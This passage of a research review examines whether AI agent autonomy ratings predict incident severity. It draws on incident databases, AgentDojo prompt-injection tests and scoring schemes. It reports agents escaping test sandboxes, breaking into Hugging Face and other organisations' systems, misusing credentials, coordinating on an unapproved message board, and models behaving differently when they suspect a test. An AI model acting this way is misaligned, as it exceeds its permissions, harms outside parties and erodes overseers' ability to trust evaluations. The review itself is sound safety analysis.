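The results also depend on who publishes the records. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main set, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewed them all. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how well independent coders would agree.

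Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on which records they collected and how they labelled them. Such a company might benefit if agents looked dangerous, but in interpreting their results they warn readers against treating the autonomy gradient as an effect of autonomy.

### Severe harm at both levels of autonomy

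Wang and colleagues studied in more detail what went wrong in 695 incidents from two public collections of news-reported cases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They included only cases in which a deployed system failed while people were using or encountering it. They coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and as high if the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. The kappa of 0.95 for autonomy, mentioned earlier, comes from 139 incidents that two coders labelled independently.

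The finding that all twelve kinds of failure occurred at both autonomy levels is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues developed the categories from the same incidents, about two-thirds of which were at low autonomy. The categories also describe failures in the interaction between people and the system, such as a user being unable to stop it, rather than how much damage resulted.

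Individual cases are more informative about severity, and some of the gravest involve chatbots with little autonomy. A chatbot on a Meta service told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address to meet at. He died while trying to get there. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after growing attached to a Character.AI companion chatbot over ten months, and a lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled the attachment. A Belgian man also died by suicide after becoming dependent on a companion chatbot over six weeks. These reports can't establish how far the chatbots caused the deaths, but the chatbots didn't need to be able to act on their own to be involved.

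The best-known failures at high autonomy, including the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage described earlier, mostly damaged data and services. In another, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor erased the production database and every volume-level backup of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. These losses were serious, but most people would consider the deaths worse.

Incidents at high autonomy can also be fatal. Wang and colleagues include a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while using Autopilot. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. A much less severe incident involved OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. High autonomy is therefore a poor guide to an incident's severity.

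Comparing companion chatbots with coding agents is arguably an unfair test of autonomy ratings. The CVSS base score, for instance, covers damage to systems and data, so a scheme built on it was never meant to predict how a conversation affects a vulnerable person. That limit is reasonable, but an organisation that used such a scheme to decide which of its AI systems needed attention could overlook a companion chatbot. More autonomous agents might still cause worse incidents than less autonomous ones when they do the same work on the same system. This is plausible because a coding assistant that only suggests commands can't delete a database unless a person runs one of them, but neither collection of incidents contains enough matched cases to test it.

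The PocketOS deletion also shows how much permissions matter. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, but it used an access token that was issued for managing web domains and could also delete production data.

The best evidence in the study that autonomy itself affects severity is how often people could see a problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The speed of the PocketOS deletion illustrates this. It happened in 54 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and six low-autonomy ones (about 1%). The difference is smaller for incidents that nobody could effectively repair, which made up 8% of high-autonomy incidents and 5% of low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the counts reflect what journalists reported and the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent.

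Wang and colleagues' search also missed some incidents. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, 23 met their criteria. If that proportion holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omission affects the counts more than the list of failures.

### Why fitting a scheme to past incidents is not prediction

It is easy to fit well-known incidents into a classification scheme. Kumar and colleagues classified incident records using OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. They assigned at least one category to each of the 451 records within the list's scope, and more than one to 350 of them. They describe the result as a searchable index, not a severity score. An unofficial, AI-assisted review from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also classifies ten known incidents.

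Mapping past incidents onto an autonomy rating scheme can reveal gaps in the scheme, but it can't show that the scheme predicts severity. This is because the person doing the mapping already knows what happened, and the list of incidents leaves out agents that never caused serious harm.

### Agents that crossed boundaries during cyber tests

Several organisations reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside approved limits during tests of the agents' hacking skills. These cases have unusually detailed information about the set-up, including the exact number of test runs for two of them.

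The most serious incident began inside OpenAI. In its first disclosure, in July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had tested several models with reduced safeguards in an environment without direct internet access. The agents got out of the environment, searched for answers to the test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

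OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and obtained credentials for several of its systems. Earlier agent activity had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products. In an independent investigation, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in those tests.

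The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), three Claude models had compromised systems belonging to three real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was still connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

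In a similar case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unapproved actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In passages that Willison quotes, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

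| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | No direct access | None | Open access |
| Agents or runs | Tens of thousands of agents | 141,006 runs | 122 runs |
| Number that crossed the boundary | About 700 in the attack | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Known harm to outsiders | Private data and credentials taken | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | None |

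Anthropic's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), amount to one run in about 23,500, and AISI's amount to one in 12. Crossing the boundary was far more common in AISI's tests, but the known consequences were milder. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system. Anthropic's rate is also too low if some of its 141,006 runs had no connection to outside systems, since an agent in those runs could not have attacked any. Even so, the cases illustrate that a high rate of misbehaviour need not mean severe harm.

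Most autonomy ratings would have put all these agents near the top. They planned their own steps, ran code and worked for long periods without approval, which is probably level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Yet the outcomes ranged from no known harm to a break-in at a company's production servers. Differences in autonomy can't explain much of that range if the agents would all have been rated about the same.

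A rating based on the planned set-up could also have been too low. Under AIVSS, an agent that acts alone only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) scores 0.5 for autonomy instead of 1. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work separately, which suggests a 0 for multi-agent coordination. An agent that keeps no memory after its session scores 0.5 for persistence. In practice, the agents escaped the sandbox, worked together and left messages that others could use later. Scoring these three factors on what the agents did would add two points to the factor sum.

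Meta's Rule of Two would have had the same problem. OpenAI's agents would have passed it because, on paper, they had no sensitive access and no way to communicate externally. As with EchoLeak, reviewers would have wrongly believed that a route was closed.

The task itself made a large difference. On the test behind the Hugging Face incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their unapproved message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates the relative rate as follows:

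(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. This figure measures how often agents coordinated outside their limits, not how much harm they did. It shows that task difficulty can strongly affect an agent's behaviour, but none of the ratings discussed here includes difficulty. AISI's tests may have had a similar problem, since an error in the instructions led some agents to believe their task was unsolvable.

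Whether an agent stops also affects how much damage it does. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a research model ended its attack when it identified the computer it had entered as unrelated to its task. Bouke examined 22 reports of agents acting outside approved limits. In 13, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help.

Only one of the 22 reports, about the deletion of a production database, came from ordinary deployment. The rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training. Test agents often have weaker safeguards than released products, and their tasks may reward them for breaking into systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the Claude models in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents ran without the usual cyber safeguards. These incidents show that some agents can cause serious harm, but they are a poor basis for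 estimating how severe failures typically are in commercial use.

### Usage data and missing denominators

Researchers can't turn incident counts into rates without knowing how often people use each type of agent. The best public information comes from companies that can observe their own products. Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls, discussed earlier, estimated that about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who was not there.

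Supervision also varied with task complexity. A person was involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for highly complex ones. A comparison of supervised and unsupervised agents would therefore partly compare easy tasks with difficult ones.

Wang and colleagues coded 35% of their incidents as high autonomy, while 27% of Anthropic's tool calls had no apparent human involvement. Dividing one percentage by the other would not give a meaningful relative risk, because the two studies define autonomy differently. The incidents also span ten years and many companies' products, while the calls come from one company over a few months.

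Anthropic also counted individual calls rather than agents or runs, so an agent that edits a file 200 times contributes far more calls than one that makes a single large payment. Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls into one run, and could not tell whether an action took place in a live system or a test. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the data are less informative about agents in finance or medicine.

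For Claude Code, the session is a more natural unit because Anthropic can follow a whole session. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. If someone matched sessions like these with reports of lost data or other damage, they could calculate how often coding agents cause harm at different levels of supervision.

Supervision would still need a definition. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who lets the agent work while watching it closely may catch a mistake sooner than someone who approves every step without reading. A rating based only on the approval setting would score the first person's agent as more autonomous.

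Counting sessions helps estimate how likely harm is, but estimating severity also requires a count of failures that did little damage. Suppose agents with high autonomy ratings have 100 failures, of which ten cost $100,000 each and 90 cost $1,000 each. The average loss is $10,900, but if only the ten expensive failures become public, it appears to be $100,000. If minor failures are more likely to become public when agents are closely supervised, perhaps because a person was there to notice them, the highly rated agents' failures will look more severe even if both groups have the same losses.

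Companies could reduce this problem by logging minor failures and near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they caused harm. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting such events. Srivastava and Sah suggest that researchers work directly with organisations that run AI systems, because public databases mainly capture events that attract attention.

### What a valid test would need

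No published study appears to have rated a group of agents before deployment and then compared the ratings with later losses. Srivastava and Sah say a study of automation and harm would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with low automation. Experts would judge each system's automation level, with agreement between them (kappa) above 0.75. The study would also need loss figures and data on the population of deployments that the incidents came from.

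The two main collections of incidents meet only some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Agent Incident Registry | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 incidents | 487 records, many without realised harm | 695 incidents |
| At least 75 at low automation | 83 records about assistants in the main set, 7 with realised harm | 453 incidents |
| Kappa above 0.75 for automation | Not measured | 0.95 |
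| Losses in numbers | Too few to analyse | Only in some case descriptions |
| Population of deployments | No | No |
| Rating made before the incident | No | No |

The last row is not on Srivastava and Sah's list, but, as explained earlier, a test of prediction depends on it.

Srivastava and Sah chose their sample sizes to detect at least a threefold difference linked to automation, with a 90% chance of success. They were mainly interested in whether harm occurs. Severity needs a separate calculation because losses vary so widely. Researchers would normally compare the logarithms of losses, so that the step from $1,000 to $10,000 counts the same as the step from $10,000 to $100,000. Suppose about two-thirds of losses are within a factor of ten of the typical loss, in either direction. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of agents at the usual 5% significance level,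 a study would need roughly:

incidents per group = 21 ÷ (log₁₀ of the ratio between typical losses)²

Detecting a tenfold difference would therefore require about 21 incidents in each group, a threefold difference about 92, and a twofold difference about 232. Each incident would need a known loss and an agent that was rated beforehand. A moderately large study could show whether highly rated agents cause far worse incidents, but a modest difference would be hard to detect with existing records.

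A study would also need a common scale for losses. It could compare refunds and stolen money in dollars, but it would need a rule for weighing them against hours of lost service or injuries to patients. Researchers could avoid some of these judgements by studying one type of work at a time, such as processing payments. That would also make it easier to compare agents with similar access.

Showing that autonomy causes severe losses is harder still. Srivastava and Sah suggest looking for rules that change supervision for reasons unrelated to an agent's reliability. For example, if a bank requires human review for payments above $10,000, researchers could compare losses on payments just below and just above the limit. These payments are almost the same size, so a difference in losses would probably reflect the review. The comparison would fail if employees split large payments to avoid review.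 Researchers could also compare places that introduced similar oversight rules at different times.

A rating can predict severity even if autonomy doesn't cause it, as in the earlier example of the firm that put most of its highly autonomous agents on payments. The firm could use its ratings to decide which agents to check first, but requiring more approvals would not make its incidents less costly. The ratings would also stop predicting severity if the firm moved its highly autonomous agents to less valuable work.

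Without waiting for better public records, an organisation with many agents could start testing whether autonomy ratings predict severity. It would save each agent's rating, tools and permissions at deployment, and save a new version whenever any of them changed. It would also log every failure, including the harmless ones, with the cost of damage and repairs. After enough failures, it could check whether the ratings predicted that cost better than simply knowing whether the agent could change live data.

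## What red-team tests show

In a red-team test, people deliberately attack an agent or put it in a difficult situation, then record what it does. Researchers can run the same agent twice with one property changed, a comparison that incident records almost never allow. They also know how many runs went well, so they can calculate a failure rate, which they can't do from incident records alone. Because nobody suffers a real loss in a test, researchers can grade how harmful an agent's actions would be, but not how much a particular company would lose.

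Many tests report only the attack-success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. That rate measures how likely an attack is to succeed, so researchers who want to measure severity have to grade what the agent did.

### A severity scale for test runs

Owiredu-Ashley graded test runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing a task for its user. A program then checks the agent's tool calls and grades the run by the worst thing the agent did for the attacker.

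| Level | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful | The agent does only the user's task |
| L1 | A control blocked a harmful action | The agent tries to use a tool that a defence has removed |
| L2 | A reversible action affected only the user | The agent creates a draft |
| L3 | An irreversible action affected only the user | The agent deletes a file |
| L4 | The effect reached someone else or shared data | The agent emails information to an outsider |
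| L5 | Someone gained new access or powers | The agent shares a file with an outsider |
| L6 | Several harmful actions escalated | The agent leaks information, then deletes the sent message |

The program checks, in order, whether an action gave anyone new access, reached another party, or was irreversible. It sets the level from the first "yes" rather than adding up the answers. It counts an action as harmful only if the action serves the attacker's stated goal, so an email the user asked for stays at L0.

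An agent's tools limit how severe a single action can be. Of the 24 tools in the simulated office, 14 only read information and rate L0 on the scale. Four others can reach L3 at most, for example by deleting a file. The remaining six can reach L4 or L5 because they send email, share files or change calendar events that involve other people. Counting tools would wrongly rank an agent with the first 18 above an agent with only the other six, since the first could not exceed L3 in one action and the second could reach L5.

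Treating read-only tools as harmless works in AgentDojo's office but would fail elsewhere. The EchoLeak attack succeeded against Microsoft 365 Copilot even though Copilot had only read access. The levels also depend on the environment, so adding text to a file is L3 in AgentDojo, where the drive keeps no earlier versions, but would be L2 if the drive kept them. The value of the information doesn't affect the level, and leaking a lunch menu or a payroll file would be L4 in either case.

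Three language models also graded 188 of the runs, using plain descriptions of the agents' actions. Their grades agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, far better than the agreement on imagined harms in *Farsight*. This is probably because the graders had a record of completed actions. But the task was also fairly easy. The program graded 173 of the 188 runs as L0 or L4, so the models mostly had to distinguish harmless runs from those that affected an outsider.

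All three models graded every L6 run as L4. Owiredu-Ashley considers this a blind spot, but the L4 grades may be partly justified. L6 requires each harmful action to be more severe than the one before. In the standard example, emailing information to an outsider is L4 and deleting the sent message is L3, so severity falls at the second step. The rule would also rank saving a note and then deleting a file (L2, then L3) above a single leak of confidential data. Results that depend on L6 should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

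### The same tools with different models

Owiredu-Ashley tested four models with the same tools. Each model did five office tasks under each of five attacks, once with no defence and once with a defence called spotlighting, which marks off outside text so the model can recognise it. The two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did 25 more tasks under one of the attacks. These runs total 300. Another 110 runs, all with GPT-4o mini, tested a filter that removes dangerous tools. No run in the study ended at L1 or L2.

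| Model and defence | Runs | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | Attack-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no defence | 50 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini, spotlighting | 50 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both conditions | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, both conditions | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, both conditions | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
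| GPT-4o mini, no defence (filter test) | 55 | 28 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini, tool filter | 55 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Without a defence, GPT-4o mini did something harmful in 35 of 50 runs, and one of those runs reached L6. The other three models stayed at L0 in every run. All four had the same tools and the same supervision, so a rating based on those features would have scored them the same and could not have predicted the difference.

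This difference is in how often the models did harm. Three of them never failed, so the test cannot show how severe their failures would be. But with the same configuration, the worst outcome can range from no harm to the top of the scale, depending on the model.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, resisted as well as the two frontier models, so capability alone does not explain the difference. Owiredu-Ashley thinks safety training is a more likely explanation. But the study presented the hidden instructions in only one way, and attackers who adapt to a defence have often beaten systems that did well on fixed attacks. The samples were also small. GPT-5.4 had no failures in 25 undefended runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

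The attack-success rate missed some of the harm. AgentDojo counted 24 successful attacks in GPT-4o mini's 50 undefended runs, but the program found harmful actions in 35. So in at least 11 runs, the agent did something harmful even though AgentDojo recorded the attack as a failure. One possible reason is that some attacks have two steps and the agent completed only one.

The choice of attacks also affects the spread of levels. An attack aimed only at deleting a file normally stops at L3, and half of GPT-4o mini's 50 undefended runs came from the extra tasks, which all used the same attack. The large share of runs at L4 therefore partly reflects the test's design and doesn't show how severe the hijacking of an office agent typically is.

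### Removing tools

The tool filter is the clearest case of changing one dimension while keeping the model the same. It cut the attack-success rate from 40% to 0%, and harmful runs fell from 27 of 55 to 1 of 55, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

In the one remaining harmful run, the filter had removed the email tool but left the calendar, which the agent needed to schedule the lunch its user had asked for. The agent created a second event and invited the attacker's outside address, and the invitation sent the attacker's message there. AgentDojo checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence.

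The one harmful run with the filter was at L4, as were 24 of the 27 harmful runs without it. The filter made harm much rarer, but there is no sign that it made the remaining harm milder, though one run is too few to tell. Severity may not fall because several calendar tools can also reach outsiders, and removing a tool lowers the worst possible outcome only if no remaining tool can do equal damage.

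An assessor could reasonably give this agent 0.5 on OWASP's tools factor both with and without email, so its autonomy rating might not change.

### Fewer successes but worse failures

Spotlighting had a less clear effect. It lowered GPT-4o mini's attack-success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks getting past the defence became more dangerous.

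If a defence can do this, a low attack-success rate is poor evidence of low severity. But the study does not establish that spotlighting caused the increase from one such run to three. If spotlighting had no effect and the four runs fell at random between the two conditions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time. The fall in attack success, from 24 runs to 20, could also easily be chance. If the L6 runs belong at L4, as the language models judged, the increase is from zero runs to one.

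A larger test would be cheap. Researchers would need about 500 runs in each condition to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% and a 6% share of very severe runs. Owiredu-Ashley's 410 runs cost less than $15, so 1,000 would cost under $40 at the same average price. But the runs would need to cover many different tasks and attacks, because repeating the same few would mostly measure how the agent handles those few. Results varied even between GPT-4o mini's two undefended batches, with harmful actions in 70% of runs in one and 49% in the other.

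### Human approval

Approval is harder to test than tools because the result depends on the approver as well as the agent. One solution is to keep the agent's actions fixed and change only the approval check. Anthropic came close to this when it compared paid testers with an automatic system on the same dangerous commands. Waghmare and Sufi also came close when they applied two approval rules to the same recorded runs.

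Both studies measured how many harmful actions a check would catch, but not how severe the missed ones were. Grading the missed actions by severity would show whether reviewers mostly stop the most severe failures, as in the lending example, or miss severe and trivial ones at the same rate.

Recorded runs also cannot show whether an agent would stop after a refusal or look for another way to do the same thing, so testing this requires live runs.

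### Memory and workflow

Kim and colleagues link memory and flexible workflows to easier attacks, but their evidence comes from a survey, not from tests that changed only the memory or only the workflow. It also doesn't show whether the failures would be more severe.

A direct test of memory would need two sessions. The agent would read a page with hidden instructions in the first, then do an unrelated task with access to private data in the second. Researchers would repeat this with no memory, memory that ends after each session and memory that carries over, keeping the model and tools the same, and would grade the severity of any harm in the second session. If memory only lets the attacker influence the second session, harmful runs should become more common but not more severe, because the tools in that session limit the damage. If memory also stores passwords or customer data, it could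 increase severity too.

The results of such a test depend on what access the attacker starts with. Kim and colleagues class direct tampering with an agent's memory as an attack that requires existing access to the agent's internal parts, and they consider such attacks severe but less practical. A test that begins by writing false entries directly into memory would skip the step that an outsider might find hardest. It would measure what poisoned memory can do, but overstate how much risk memory adds if all the agent's attackers are outsiders.

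To test workflow, researchers could compare a sequence of steps fixed by the developer with one that the model plans. Both versions should be able to make the same kinds of change, so that tool breadth stays constant. A fixed sequence that never calls the email tool, for instance, has effectively removed it. Freedom to plan could still increase severity, because some of the worst outcomes require several actions in a row. For example, an agent cannot leak a file and then delete the evidence if only one step in its script can change anything.

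### Models that leave their sandbox

Tests can also measure whether an agent exceeds its limits when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic ran several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

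A company that replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 in one of its agents might therefore see this behaviour fall to about a thirteenth of its earlier rate, even if the agent's tools, memory and supervision stayed the same. None of the ten AIVSS factors is designed to capture such a change. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would capture it better, because each one applies to a particular model.

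These percentages again measure frequency, so opening a harmless log file and using the password to a live database would each count as one scenario. Leaving a sandbox can have minor consequences. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, and Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

How well a model stays within its limits does not necessarily predict how well it resists attackers. Despite its 39% in the sandbox test, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document, but refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested. A single score for "model safety" would hide these differences, much as a single autonomy score hides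 differences in design.

AISI's cyber tests point to another large difference between models. Mythos 5 took unapproved actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122 in total, so if both organisations counted the same way, the other models took unapproved actions in 1 of their 79 runs. This comparison is less controlled than the sandbox test because the models may not have had identical tasks and instructions.

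The two organisations also describe the consequences differently. AISI knew of no real-world harm, while Anthropic states that the actions affected real people and organisations. Both can be right, because a failed attempt to break into a system may still take up its owner's time. Researchers studying severity would need a rule for grading such cases before they started.

The safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. A cyber test of Mythos 5.2 may therefore overstate what someone could do with an agent built on Fable 5.2, even if agents built on the two products have the same autonomy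 rating.

### When a model suspects a test

Test results are a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that they regarded a situation as a test and that this had influenced a decision. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either the direction or the size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes among the limits of its assessment.

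The sandbox result of 3.1% is too low an estimate for real use if Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it thought someone was watching, but too high if it misbehaved because it thought nothing was real.

Anthropic's cyber tests show why the second possibility deserves attention. The company first disclosed three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which Anthropic's first search had missed. In all four cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. The error made the same actions more severe, because attacks that would have been harmless in a simulation gave Claude unauthorised access to other people's computers.

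Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The search covered too many kinds of tests and training runs to give a useful failure rate.

Researchers could estimate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, then comparing how often the model crosses a boundary and how severe its actions are. A model might cross boundaries equally often in both versions but choose more damaging actions in one.

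### Failures without an attacker

Most of the severity-graded tests above involve someone trying to misuse the agent. Kumar and colleagues checked how well one such benchmark, InjecAgent, covers the kinds of failure in their incident registry. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, one for each combination of 62 attacks and 17 tools that a user might call. In every case, an attacker has put instructions into the information a tool returns.

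Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to the registry's twelve types of system, classing 434 as resembling office assistants, 434 as browser agents and 186 as coding agents. No cases matched the other nine types, which include multi-agent systems and memory stores. These counts depend on judgement, because InjecAgent runs all its cases in one general-purpose framework and Kumar and colleagues assigned them to types according to the user's tool. Every case involves an attacker, whichever type it is assigned to.

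The registry has 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 of which involved realised harm. Some concern robots or self-driving vehicles, which a benchmark for language-model agents would not be expected to cover. Of the 81 records of realised harm in which a generative AI system took the action, 34 (42%) were failures without an attacker. That share is large enough to make attack tests an incomplete basis for judging severity, although it is not a rate for deployed agents.

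Other well-known benchmarks fill only part of the gap. AgentDojo includes 97 ordinary tasks, but its 629 security cases all involve an attack. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request from its user. ToolEmu covers mistakes that arise from unclear instructions, as Owiredu-Ashley notes, but a language model simulates the results of the tool calls, so the damage depends on what that model generates.

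Kumar and colleagues suggest testing agents without malicious content by varying workload, permissions, system state and recovery options. For the database agent with administrator rights, a tester could assign a routine clean-up job on a copy of the customer records, label a live table as temporary, and make the latest backup fail. The tester could then rerun the job with a working backup, or with credentials that cannot delete anything, to measure how much each change reduces the loss.

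## How sums, products, maxima and gates rank the same agents

Tests like these can measure how much each property of an agent adds to the harm. A rating scheme also needs a rule for combining the properties, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two agents even when assessors agree on every fact about them.

| Rule | Method | What it assumes about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add the scores | A high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, at a fixed rate |
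| Product | Multiply the scores | Each dimension scales the others, so a zero anywhere makes the result zero |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | No trade-offs: lowering any other score changes nothing |
| Gate | Check whether certain conditions all hold | No trade-offs: one missing condition means "no", however high the other scores are |

When every answer is yes or no, a sum counts the yeses, the maximum is an "or" because one yes is enough, and the product is an "and" because every answer must be yes. A gate is also an "and", but it usually covers only two or three conditions that its designer chose.

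### Two agents with the same flaw

Suppose the research agent with forty read-only tools also exchanges work with several other agents and leaves logs that nobody can follow. The database agent still acts alone in production with administrator rights. Both have a flaw with a CVSS base score of 5.0, and an assessor scores the ten AIVSS factors as follows.

| Factor | Research agent | Database agent |
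|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 1 | 0 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Factor sum | 6 | 4 |

With the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for safeguards, the scores are:

research agent: 5 + (10 − 5) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 7.9 (High)

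database agent: 5 + (10 − 5) × 0.4 × 0.97 = 6.9 (Medium)

OWASP tells assessors to act on differences that cross a band boundary, so a team following this advice would deal with the research agent first. Other rules applied to the same factor scores rank the agents differently.

| Rule | Research agent | Database agent | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten factors | 6 | 4 | Research agent |
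| Product of all ten, with levels 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Product of all ten, with levels renumbered 1, 2 and 3 | 972 | 144 | Research agent |
| Maximum of all ten | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Gate: acts alone in production and can change live data | No | Yes | Database agent |
| Sum of autonomy and tools | 0.5 | 2 | Database agent |
| Product of autonomy and tools | 0 | 1 | Database agent |
| Maximum of autonomy and tools | 0.5 | 1 | Database agent |

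Multiplying all ten factors doesn't separate most agents, because they score 0 on at least one factor and so their product is 0. Renumbering the levels from 1 to 3 removes the zeros, but it puts the research agent nearly seven times higher, although neither agent has changed. Taking the maximum also fails to separate most agents, because they have the top score on at least one factor.

In the last three rows, the assessor considers only autonomy and tools, and every rule ranks the database agent first. Much of the gate's advantage in this example therefore comes from choosing the right two dimensions, and a sum of those two would work equally well. A gate with the wrong conditions would at best rank the two agents equally. Meta's Rule of Two, for instance, allows both agents.

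In a worked example from Liu and colleagues, the maximum score determines an agent's rating, rather than the sum. Their tool-using agent scores 25 in total across ARC's twelve dimensions, an average of 2.08 out of 3. It is rated High because two dimensions, the systems it can reach and the paths by which data can leave, score 3. If both scored 2, the total would fall only to 23, but the agent would be rated Medium.

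### Whether base scores would correct the order

A defender of AIVSS can reply that the two agents would rarely have the same base score in practice, because the base score already includes impact. An attacker who controls the database agent could wipe live records, while one who controls the research agent might only spoil a literature review. OWASP's scenarios give plausible base scores of 8.7 for an agent that misuses an administrator's credentials and 2.1 for an assistant that gives inaccurate answers. With those scores, the database agent gets 9.2 (Critical) and the research agent gets 6.7 (Medium), which is the right order.

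This reply is fair, but the correction comes entirely from the base scores. The factors counteract it, shrinking a gap of 6.6 points to 2.5. If the research agent's flaw stayed at 5.0, the database agent's flaw would need a base score of about 6.6 for the two agents to score the same.

The reply also requires someone to score the flaw separately for each deployment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base metrics as constant across user environments. It adds that software makers and databases such as NVD typically publish only base scores, and that each organisation is responsible for adjusting them to its own environment. If both agents contain the same faulty library, their owners may look up the same base score.

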